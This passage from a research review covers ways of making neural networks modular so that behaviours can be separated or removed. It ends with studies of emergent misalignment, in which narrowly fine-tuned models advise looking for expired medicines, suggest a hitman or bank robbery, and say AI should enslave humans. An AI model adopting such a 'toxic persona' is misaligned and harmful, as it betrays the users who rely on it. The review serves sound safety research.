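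The model is linear, which is an important simplification. One matrix can satisfy both of its goals at once, but no network with a single output can satisfy both the "and" and the "or" goal. The researchers therefore also studied goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. In that case, the population first became modular and then moved between the two solutions each time the goal switched.

### How robust the effect is

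Modularity depends on how often the goals change. If one goal lasts too long (more than about 1/ε in the model), the population drifts toward the tangled solution. If the two goals need slightly different modules, each goal also has to last long enough for the population to adapt. Modularity decays once the goals stop changing, so a developer could not rely on one early phase of varied training to keep a model modular through later training on a single goal.

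Some evidence from nature supports this. Bacteria that live inside other cells, where conditions are fairly constant, seem to have less modular metabolic networks than bacteria in changing environments such as soil. But it is unclear how many natural environments change modularly, with the same subproblems returning in new combinations.

Attempts to reproduce the effect in simulations have had mixed results. Clune and colleagues got modular networks by alternating goals in the retina task, but the effect was strong only when the goals changed at certain rates. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, repeated the retina experiment and got networks that were not modular, whether or not the goals changed. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not help. Their simulation used a simpler way to choose parents than the original, and they did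 not test the logic circuits.

The team suggested that constant switching between the same two goals might favor non-modular networks tuned to that one switch, or that their search might have been unable to find the modular solutions. They proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with the same subproblems and never repeating one. One reader then tried something similar with a network trained by gradient descent on pairs of handwritten digits. The network had to output ax + by, where x and y were the digits, and a and b changed every ten passes through the data. Replacing one digit disturbed the network's internal activity about 20 percent less than in networks trained only to add. This result came from about four runs, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

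The team also planned a closer copy of the 2005 experiment. In a later post from the series that CallumMcDougall (2022) collected in *Selection Theorems*, they said the result was still unreplicated, mentioned that Kashtan was willing to share the original code, and invited others to test the logic circuits. They do not seem to have published a completed replication. Their failure suggests that the effect depends on details that the theory leaves out, but it doesn't refute the 2005 result, especially since Clune and colleagues reproduced it under some conditions.

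Whether modularity evolves may also depend on how mutations change weights. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply a weight by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. With modular goals, only multiplication produced modular structure. Multiplication leaves a weight of zero unchanged and barely changes a weight close to zero, so missing links tend to stay missing, whereas addition moves small weights as easily as large ones. Gradient descent also adds to weights, but its steps follow the slope of the loss instead of being random, so the comparison does not show whether it would produce modular structure.

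### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested a different explanation for modularity, which does not require a changing environment. Connections in a brain take material to build, space to house and energy to run. If evolution favors networks with fewer and shorter connections, modularity could appear as a by-product.

The cost in the 2009 model had the opposite effect, because it penalized the squares of the weights, which favored spreading a job over many small weights. A cost on the number of connections favors (1, 0), which uses one connection, over (½, ½), which uses two. But (0, 1) also uses one connection and satisfies goal 1, although it fails goal 2. The links that survive a connection cost therefore depend on the current task and may not include those needed for a later goal.

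The networks in the main experiment had eight inputs, three hidden layers with at most eight, four and two nodes, and one output. Mutations could add or remove a connection, change its strength, or change the threshold at which a node switched from negative to positive. Each population had 1,000 networks and evolved for 25,000 generations, always on the "and" question.

Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials that selected only for performance and 50 that also selected for low connection cost. The cost was the sum of the squared connection lengths after the program had placed the nodes to minimize that sum. Performance mattered more than cost, because cost affected only a randomly chosen quarter of the selection decisions.

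| Median result or share of trials | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs fall in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Separate nodes answer the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

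The second and third rows matter most because Q alone is a poor guide to function. For these rows, Clune and colleagues checked whether the best division of the wiring matched the division of the task, and whether particular nodes solved its two halves. The wiring did not divide into left and right in 44 percent of the trials with a connection cost, so this pressure often failed to produce the intended separation even in a task designed for it.

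The adaptation results come from a further experiment, for which Clune and colleagues needed 50 networks of each kind that answered perfectly. Finding them took many more trials without a connection cost (320 versus 110 for the "and" question). For each network, they filled a new population with 1,000 copies, changed the question, and counted the generations until some network answered perfectly again. The connection cost stayed in place for the networks that had evolved with it, so part of their speed may come from the continuing cost. The experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of starting out modular.

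Several controls support the main result. Adding a second objective that gave each network a random score did not raise modularity, so having two objectives was not enough. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not raise it either, so not just any steady loss of connections produces modularity, at least in this system. Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Shuffling the positions of the inputs did too, so the modules did not depend on the left pixels being close together. Another research group also found that a connection cost produced modularity when they optimized the layout of computer chips.

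As a control, Clune and colleagues tested networks on a task with no separable parts, which was to detect whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost still raised the modularity score Q, but by less than in the retina task. A penalty on connections can therefore make a network look more modular even when its task has no separate functions for modules to perform.

### Why perfect scores do not lead to modules

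To see why performance alone had not produced modular networks, Clune and colleagues mapped possible networks by connection cost and modularity. Their search program rewarded networks for performing well and for being far on the map from those it had already found. The finished map shows the best network the program found for each combination of cost and modularity.

Networks with perfect performance appeared throughout the map of connection cost and modularity, including where cost was high and modularity was low. Once a population reaches such a high-cost, low-modularity network, selection for performance alone doesn't push it toward a more modular one. Many of the populations selected only for performance got stuck in these regions before they reached a perfect score. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, lower cost was associated with higher modularity, so selection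 for low cost pushed populations toward modular designs.

The map also helps explain how adding a second objective could improve performance on the first. Populations with a connection cost had fewer connections to adjust, and they left regions where populations without the cost remained. This is consistent with the finding of Kashtan and colleagues that the best solution to a fixed goal is fitter than the modular one, because they compared the best possible solutions, while Clune and colleagues compared the solutions that evolution found.

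For language models, the map suggests that good performance is weak evidence about internal organization. Two models could have the same scores on every test and differ greatly in how easily a developer could remove one ability. The map also suggests that asking for separability need not reduce performance much, if good solutions are as varied in large models as they are in the retina networks. That is far from certain, because the retina networks have at most 23 nodes. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes the experiment as a highly abstract model with low structural accuracy, though very general in what it addresses.

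### Keeping old patterns while gaining new ones

Fine-tuning usually aims to add or change one behavior and keep the others. Neither changing goals nor connection costs resembles this aim, but Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) studied a closer match in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*. They simulated networks of ten genes, in which each gene is on or off and can switch others on or off. From given starting conditions, the network settles into a stable pattern of activity. In an animal, the same genes might settle into different patterns in different parts of the body.

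In one simulation study, 200 populations evolved toward one pattern of gene states for 500 generations. For the next 1,500 generations, selection favored both that pattern and a new one. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states. Modularity rose in most populations, and the modules tended to match the two groups of genes. In one example, the modularity score Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

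Espinosa-Soto and Wagner attribute the rise in modularity to interference. If a gene that must change state influences a gene that must stay the same, the network cannot easily produce both patterns, so selection removes the link between them. Their other results fit this account. Modularity did not rise under selection for the first pattern alone. It also did not rise when the two patterns differed in every gene, although those populations still evolved to produce both. Adding a third pattern that divided the genes into smaller groups raised modularity further.

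The modules also made some later changes easier. After evolving networks with three patterns, the researchers selected for a fourth that combined half of one old pattern with half of another. The networks acquired it much faster than they acquired a random pattern.

This kind of modularity lasted for at least 10,000 generations without any change in the goals, because a single network always had to produce both patterns. The same requirement may also explain modularity in bacteria from changing environments, since a bacterium that meets several environments needs several patterns of gene activity. However, the mutation rule in this simulation kept networks sparse, at about two or three regulators per gene. Sparseness alone was not enough to increase modularity, which stayed the same under selection for one pattern, but the experiment does not show whether selection for both patterns would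 increase it in a densely connected network.

A different simulation of gene networks did not reproduce this result. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes hosts and parasites whose target patterns kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest. This model presented its targets one after the other instead of together, and it used continuous instead of on-off gene activity.

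If the difference in timing matters, it would affect how developers should train. Fine-tuning on a new behavior and returning to the old one later is like alternating targets. Mixing data for both behaviors in every batch is closer to what Espinosa-Soto and Wagner did. Their result also suggests that the data should include cases where one behavior must change while the other stays the same. If refusal and medical knowledge always varied together in the data, training would put little pressure on the model to separate them.

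*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) studies networks that learn during their lifetimes. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the paper's simulation, an organism has to learn which foods are nutritious and which are poisonous. It sees four foods in summer and four different ones in winter. Each season lasts five days, and a lifetime covers three summers and three winters. The program reassigns the poisonous foods at random for each lifetime, so organisms cannot inherit the answers.

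An organism that remembers the summer foods through the winter does well as soon as summer returns. Evolution set the initial wiring, including neurons that could raise or lower how fast other parts of the network learned. After 20,000 generations, the networks evolved with a connection cost were more modular than those evolved without one. They learned the foods faster in their first summer and winter, and they remembered more of them in later years.

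The advantage shrank when the seasons were longer, although it remained significant when they were four times as long. The task also made modularity somewhat easier to evolve, because summer and winter foods used separate inputs. A language model receives harmless and dangerous chemistry questions through the same inputs and in much the same words, so it would have to learn to separate them.

### Selecting for separability directly

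Evolution selects for adaptability only indirectly, because a network's current fitness does not depend on how well its descendants will adapt. A trainer can avoid this problem by making a trial edit during training, measuring the result, and including it in the loss. The trainer also knows in advance which behaviors should be separate.

One way to do this is to reward a chosen structure. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* applies this idea to the retina task, guiding evolution with explicit objectives for the shape of the network. But a network can have the desired shape without the desired division of labor, as the task with no separable parts showed. A more direct approach would be to score what happens when someone removes the part. Suppose a developer wants all hazardous knowledge to sit in one removable part. "Full" refers to the whole model and "cut" to the model without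 that part. The training loss could then be

L = L_keep(full) + L_hazard(full) + λ[L_keep(cut) + max(0, c − L_hazard(cut))].

The first two terms train the whole model to do well on ordinary and hazardous material. The bracketed terms train the cut model to stay good at ordinary material and be bad at hazardous material, and λ sets their weight. c is the loss of a model with no knowledge of the hazard, so there is no reward for making the cut model worse than that.

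This loss does not measure whether a little fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. An adaptation test like the one used by Clune and colleagues could measure this by counting how many training steps the cut model needs to regain the ability. For hazardous knowledge, it should need about as many steps as a model that never had the knowledge. For a safeguard that developers want to edit, a legitimate change should take few steps.

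Even direct selection covers only the edits that the trainer tries. The AI Safety Camp team suspected that repeated switching between two goals had produced networks tuned to that one switch. Repeated training on one ablation could similarly produce a model that passes only that test. Developers could vary the edits during training and hold out some kinds for testing afterward.

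## Modularity pressures in networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights of a single network at once, whereas simulated evolution selects among a population of networks. A pressure toward modularity therefore has to act through the gradient of the loss, or through a rule that the programmer applies between steps.

A penalty on the number of connections, which worked for Clune and colleagues, does not carry over directly to gradient descent. In evolution, a mutation can delete a connection outright, and selection then favors the network with fewer connections. Gradient descent shrinks a weight gradually, and the number of connections stays the same until the weight reaches exactly zero, so the penalty provides no gradient to reduce it.

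Researchers usually substitute a penalty that falls smoothly as a weight shrinks, and its shape matters. In the example from the last section, two weights had to satisfy a + b = 1. Three common penalties rank the solutions differently:

| Penalty on each weight w | Cost of (1, 0) | Cost of (½, ½) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of w | 1 | 0.5 | Spreads the job over both weights |
| Size of w, ignoring its sign | 1 | 1 | No preference |
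| Logarithm of (1 + size of w) | 0.69 | 0.81 | Concentrates the job in one weight |

Weight decay, a standard part of training, is the squared penalty, so ordinary training has a mild bias toward spreading.

Networks trained without any special pressure are only slightly modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that trained image classifiers, once their weakest connections were removed, often split into clusters more cleanly than versions with the same weights shuffled, but were "still rather monolithic". *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) attributes this to modular solutions being a vanishingly small share of all the solutions to a task, which is much the same reason that Kashtan and colleagues gave for evolution.

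### Penalizing long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark, in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training in 2023. They gave every neuron a position in space and charged for the length of each connection. In its simplest form, the loss becomes

L = L_task + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons i and j, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distance breaks the tie in the second row of the table, because a job now costs least when it runs through short connections. On simple tasks, the resulting modules were visible in a drawing of the network.

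Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Their added term uses the logarithm:

λ Σ log(1 + (dᵢⱼ − dₛ)|wᵢⱼ|),

where dₛ is a constant that adjusts how much length matters compared with size. Gradient descent cannot make two neurons trade places, so the program does it from outside. Every so often, it takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer, tries swapping each one with every other neuron in the layer, and keeps the swap that lowers the cost most. Without either the swapping or the distance weighting, the networks were less modular.

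The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on three small grid-world tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal on a 4×4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The second was a three-dimensional version of the first, and in the third the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys. With a strong enough penalty, the networks developed a separate module for movement along each axis, and the researchers confirmed what the modules did by changing their weights. The modules became fully independent in the obstacle tasks. In the key task, both modules kept using the identity of the correct key because both needed it.

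Success rates fell moderately as the penalty rose. Networks with strong penalties also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. A penalty on all connections most affects whatever contributes least to the score, which could include a safeguard that matters only in rare situations.

As with the summer and winter foods in the last section, this division was easy to find because the positions along each axis had their own inputs.

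### Separate wiring without separate jobs

A more direct approach is to divide the neurons into groups in advance and penalize the weights that run between groups. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to be more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, later tested whether such clusters do different jobs. Their score for a weight matrix is

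C = (sum of w² over weights inside clusters) / (sum of w² over all weights),

and they trained networks on L = L_task − λC. Their main experiments used four clusters of equal size, made by cutting each layer into consecutive blocks. Starting from clusters that an algorithm had found gave no lasting advantage.

The best two-cluster division that the clustering algorithm found in ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The new loss could raise C greatly. A one-layer transformer (the type of network used in language models) learned an arithmetic task perfectly with every component completely divided into clusters.

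Golechha and colleagues then switched off one cluster at a time, and also all but one. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. But blocks of an ordinary network specialized in particular classes too. The language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, showed hardly any specialization by type of problem with or without the clusterability loss, and performed worse with it. In a clustered GPT-2, an older language model, for about 80 percent of the examples no single cluster could predict the right answer alone. Golechha and colleagues report that the modules were no more specialized than those of ordinary networks, but suggest that specialization might exist at a finer or coarser level than the one they tested.

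The clusterability loss made circuits smaller. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to produce a particular behavior. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 percent more parameters than those in the clustered one. Removing the weights between clusters could not explain the difference, because those weights made up less than 0.4 percent of the network.

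Small circuits can still overlap. Two behaviors could each use 5 percent of a network and share most of that 5 percent. The clusterability loss has no term that discourages two clusters from learning the same thing. Even in Béna and Goodman's two-digit task, which rewarded specialization, modules specialized strongly only when they had very few connections between them. Golechha's clusters were under less pressure to specialize, because the loss acts on one weight matrix at a time and the rest of the network can still carry the same information to every cluster.

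### Training with almost no weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reduced connections much further. They trained small language models on Python code, using a hard rule instead of a penalty. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They reduced the fraction kept during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

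To measure the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every neuron and channel outside it was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

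One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies the answer to the end of the string. The circuit uses only nine connections. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text so far. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

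Although these circuits are easy to read, they are not necessarily easy to remove. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Removing the components would also cut the other 32, regardless of what they do. Gao and colleagues also report that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several neurons that also have other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

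The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its circuits, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect such models to match the best ordinary ones. As one alternative, they propose training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two, on a narrow range of behavior such as refusal or deception. They tested these translations only on simple coding tasks.

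Later small-scale studies have examined individual weights and neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights each have an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in the main block of each layer and lets only eight fire at a time. In a test of how well a short description of a neuron predicts when it fires, the sparse model scored 0.87 and an ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.61 (guessing scores 0.5). The circuits they extracted for 15 individual predictions had a median of 12 neurons.

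Circuits can also be shrunk after training, in much larger models. The method in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts with an existing model and a chosen behavior, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Each round ranks the connections between components by their effect on the behavior and cuts up to 30 percent of them. It then trains a small adapter so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. The method undoes the round if accuracy on the behavior drops by more than five percentage points or perplexity on other text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts that text, rises by more than 5 percent.

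Senthil Kumar tested four behaviors in each of eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the best one a standard search found in the unmodified model. The average reduction across all runs was a factor of 8.1. The same procedure without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so the reduction came mostly from changing the model rather than from a better search.

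Unlike the earlier methods, this one lets a developer choose which behavior to concentrate in a small circuit. But the behaviors are simple, with one-word or one-token answers, and the procedure needs pairs of prompts that differ only in what the answer should be. It tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behavior while the rest of the network remains available for everything else. To delete the behavior, a developer would also need to know that no other circuit can produce it and that nothing else depends on this one.

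### Noise that punishes mixing

Qian and colleagues looked for a pressure that acts on what neurons do, not just on how they are connected. Their network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and four outputs. Each output was a different curved function of one input, so a fully modular solution would contain four separate channels. Gradient descent normally finds a solution that mixes the inputs and then unmixes them.

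They added random noise to each neuron's activity during training. Noise of constant size produced no modules. Noise that grew with the neuron's activity, as it does in many biological neurons, produced four. The mathematics explains the difference. For a network with one hidden layer, noise with variance σ²|h|^α in a neuron with activity h raises the expected squared error by

σ² Σ w² |h|^α,

where the sum runs over all the outgoing weights w. With constant noise, α = 0 and the expression reduces to σ² Σ w². This is the squared penalty again, and it stays the same if the network rotates its information among the neurons, so mixing costs nothing. When α is 1 or 2, the penalty also depends on how active each neuron is, and mixing unrelated inputs can become expensive.

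Adding this expression to the loss, summed over layers and with α = 2, produced modules without any noise. The penalty also avoids a side effect of the noise. In small networks, stronger noise made the modules clearer but also raised the error on the task. The penalty worked even when the task required the network to combine two of the inputs first. The network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate channels after that. When the task required mixing the outputs instead, the network did so in its last layer.

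Dropout, a common training technique, may already have some of this effect. It switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, which amounts to adding noise that grows with a neuron's activity, and it produced modules in this task too. This fits an earlier finding by Lange and colleagues that dropout dramatically increased the modularity of simple image classifiers, while weight penalties had more modest effects.

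The neurons' activation function also matters. The penalty produced much weaker modules when the neurons' responses leveled off at high input. Saha and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they ablated individual neurons to separate the same two tasks. This scored 0.00 in networks whose responses leveled off, but worked fairly well (0.59) when responses could keep growing.

The main obstacle for Qian's penalty is data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs training examples that lie close together but differ in that input. If learning one function takes m examples, finding the modular structure of D functions takes roughly D × m^D. With m = 10, that is 40,000 examples for four functions and 800 million for eight. If the matching of inputs to outputs were given in advance, about ten examples would be enough in either case. Language models train on enormous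 amounts of text, but they also learn a very large number of behaviors. This is an argument for specifying where each behavior goes in the network instead of relying on training to find the modular structure.

### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, leave the weights alone and control which neurons each input can use. They divide a layer into K groups. For each image, the group with the strongest total response stays on and the program sets the others to zero. A routing term in the loss keeps the competition useful:

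L = L_task + α[average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄)].

Here q(x) gives each group's share of the response to image x, q̄ is the average of these shares over a batch of images, and H is entropy, which is high when the shares are even. The first part of the bracket rewards concentrating the response to each image in one group. The second rewards using all the groups about equally across the batch, because otherwise one group could dominate the layer early and receive all the training. The routing term does not use image labels.

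The main test used 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with one layer divided into four groups. The table compares an ordinary network, one trained with Golechha's clusterability loss, and one trained with competition. The third column shows how much information the most active group gives about the image's class, with a maximum of 1.39. For the last two columns, the researchers assigned each class to the group it activated most often, then removed each group in turn.

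| Training | Accuracy (%) | Information about class | Points lost on the removed group's own classes | Points lost on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.04 | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7 | 0.05 | 37.4 | 15.5 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8 | 0.65 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Competition reduced accuracy by about one percentage point and made the groups far more informative. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Results were similar in two other types of network.

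The ablation results are less impressive. The difference between the last two columns is 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 in the ordinary network, so by this measure removal was hardly more selective in this layer. In the next layer the gap was larger, at 18.2 points. The clusterability loss gave a bigger gap in the table, but most of the classes belonged to a few of its groups. Overall accuracy started near 58 percent, so after a loss of 22 points the network still recognized many images from the classes whose group was removed, which a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge would consider a failure.

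Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same routing term but with all the groups active. Its groups also came to specialize in particular classes, but accuracy was poor when the researchers then activated only one group at a time, because each group had learned to depend on the others. In sparse training, the winning group computes its layer's output alone from the start, so it remains usable alone.

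The sparsely trained network also depended on its training conditions. When two layers used competition, it reached 59.4 percent with one group active per layer, but only 36.2 percent with all groups active. This is a practical reason to train a model both with and without its removable part, using a loss like the one at the end of the last section.

### Whether experts specialize by topic

Many large language models already have groups of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks called experts, and a small trained router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Developers use this design mainly to make models larger without a matching increase in computation per token, and they don't specify what each expert should specialize in.

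Rossigneux and Haroun included a router of this type in their image experiments. With four groups, it reached 57.6 percent accuracy and an information score of 0.50, close to the results for competition. With 16 groups, its accuracy fell to 51.0 percent, while accuracy with competition was still 56.8 percent. Routers can therefore produce some specialization by subject without supervision, at least for photographs.

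The evidence for language models is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues, citing Guo and colleagues (2026), note that the neurons inside active experts still respond to many unrelated things. In 2024, Park and colleagues designed a model called MONET to produce experts that each have a single kind of content. Even if one expert receives most of the chemistry text, the others may also contain chemistry knowledge, and a developer would need to rule that out before removing that expert.

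### Who decides what a part contains

The balancing term that keeps one group from handling most of the data also limits what a group can specialize in. With four equally used groups, each has to handle about a quarter of the data. If text about dangerous viruses made up one part in 10,000 of the training data, it could have its own group only if there were about 10,000 groups. Even then, the loss would not favor keeping that text in one group over spreading it across many.

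The division can also change from one training run to the next. Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with four and eight groups and compared which pairs of classes each put together. Of the pairs that shared a group in the four-group network, 28 percent also shared one in the eight-group network. Chance would give about 14 percent, and splitting each group into two equal halves would give about 48. Broad categories tend to reappear, but a developer could not know in advance where a particular class would end up.

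General pressures of this kind divide a network along whatever distinctions are easiest for it to use, such as the axes of a grid or the difference between dogs and vehicles. The distinctions that matter for safety are often harder to see in the data. For example, vaccine research overlaps so much with dangerous work on viruses that these pressures do little to separate the two unless someone labels the difference and training uses the labels, as gradient routing does.

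## Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful example. It is the clearest known case of linked behaviors in language models. Training a model on one behavior also changes other behaviors that never appeared in the training data.

### Insecure code and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that consisted only of code with a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

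The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The misaligned answers included advising a bored user to look for expired medicines, suggesting a hitman to someone unhappy with their husband, and saying that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

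A control model trained on secure code for the same requests did not become misaligned. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but with users asking for it, for example to teach a class. Since the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the malicious intent implied by secretly giving insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

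The remaining control, a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but did not show the same broad misalignment on ordinary questions. The insecure-code models showed that misalignment but typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. This is close to a double dissociation, so refusing harmful requests and treating ordinary users well are at least partly separate behaviors.

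Misalignment also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The link between insecure code and other bad behavior therefore does not depend on safety training. Stopping training early does not remove the link either, because in one set of runs misalignment began to rise after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code.

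### Features that resemble characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the link between narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment. They fine-tuned the model on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

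They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong advice. They tested each by adding its direction to the model's activity as it ran, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

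The most effective feature was the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. These interventions are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. If the account is right, the feature is somewhat like the color thresholds in the butterfly wing, because training on one behavior shifts a control that many behaviors share.

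Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted personas such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". A reward is one number per answer, so it carries much less information than a written example. Rewards still produced misalignment, which suggests that the model already had a broad representation of misbehavior and training only had to strengthen it.

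### Why training finds the broad solution

Turner, Soligo and colleagues built three datasets that researchers now often use to study the effect: one of bad medical advice, one of risky financial advice and one of reckless advice about extreme sports. Members of that group later tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 bad medical answers did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. With good advice from other fields added, the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Cutting the bad advice to about a twelfth of the data removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

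A penalty on changes elsewhere did work. The training loss became

L = L_medical + λ · KL(original, fine-tuned),

where the KL divergence measures how much the two models' word probabilities differ on non-medical questions. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned general answers. The link is therefore not absolute, since some settings of the weights produce the bad medical advice alone.

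With a weaker penalty, the model appeared to have no general misalignment, but multiplying its learned weights by a larger factor brought the misalignment out. The model had still learned the broad solution, but just too weakly for it to show.

The researchers compared narrow and broad solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's activity, a very small adapter and a larger one. In all three, the broad solution had a lower loss on the bad medical advice and reached it with smaller weights. It was also more robust. They disturbed each solution x by replacing it with

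x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets its strength. At every strength, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow models became broadly misaligned.

The broad solution has smaller weights and also fits the narrow data better, so the pressure to keep weights small and the pressure to fit the data both favor it. In Kashtan and colleagues' model, by contrast, the solutions to a single goal differed only in a small penalty on the weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run with better general behavior at a similar or lower training loss.

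### The imperfect-filter hypothesis

The broad solution has a lower loss on medical questions, which is odd because a model that misbehaves only on medical questions should be able to do just as well on them. One proposed explanation is that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not before it gives bad advice, and sometimes makes mistakes.

The loss on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer, so a confident mistake is very expensive. Suppose a broadly misaligned model gives every bad medical answer in the training data a probability of 0.90. Its average loss is 0.105. A narrow model gives 98 percent of them a probability of 0.95, but its filter misses the other 2 percent, which get a probability of 0.01. Its average loss is

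0.98 × 0.051 + 0.02 × 4.605 = 0.142.

The narrow model does better on 98 percent of the questions but still has the higher loss. Gradient descent would reduce that loss by weakening the filter.

Even slight uncertainty in the filter makes the narrow model less likely to give the bad answer. For example, a question about jaw pain could be medical or dental. If the narrow model assigns a 95 percent probability to the question being one that should get bad advice, it has to lower the probability of the bad answer accordingly, while the broad model doesn't.

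There is a good objection to this hypothesis. Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and a filter could let doubtful cases through. A model that also gave bad dental advice would still be far from recommending a hitman. Researchers could test the hypothesis, because it predicts that a narrow model will be less confident in its bad advice when a question looks less medical.

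It also assumes that the model has a single setting for general misbehavior. Several researchers suspect that this setting comes from pretraining, because characters in books and on the internet who do one kind of harm often do others. The misalignment of base models is consistent with that idea but does not prove it.

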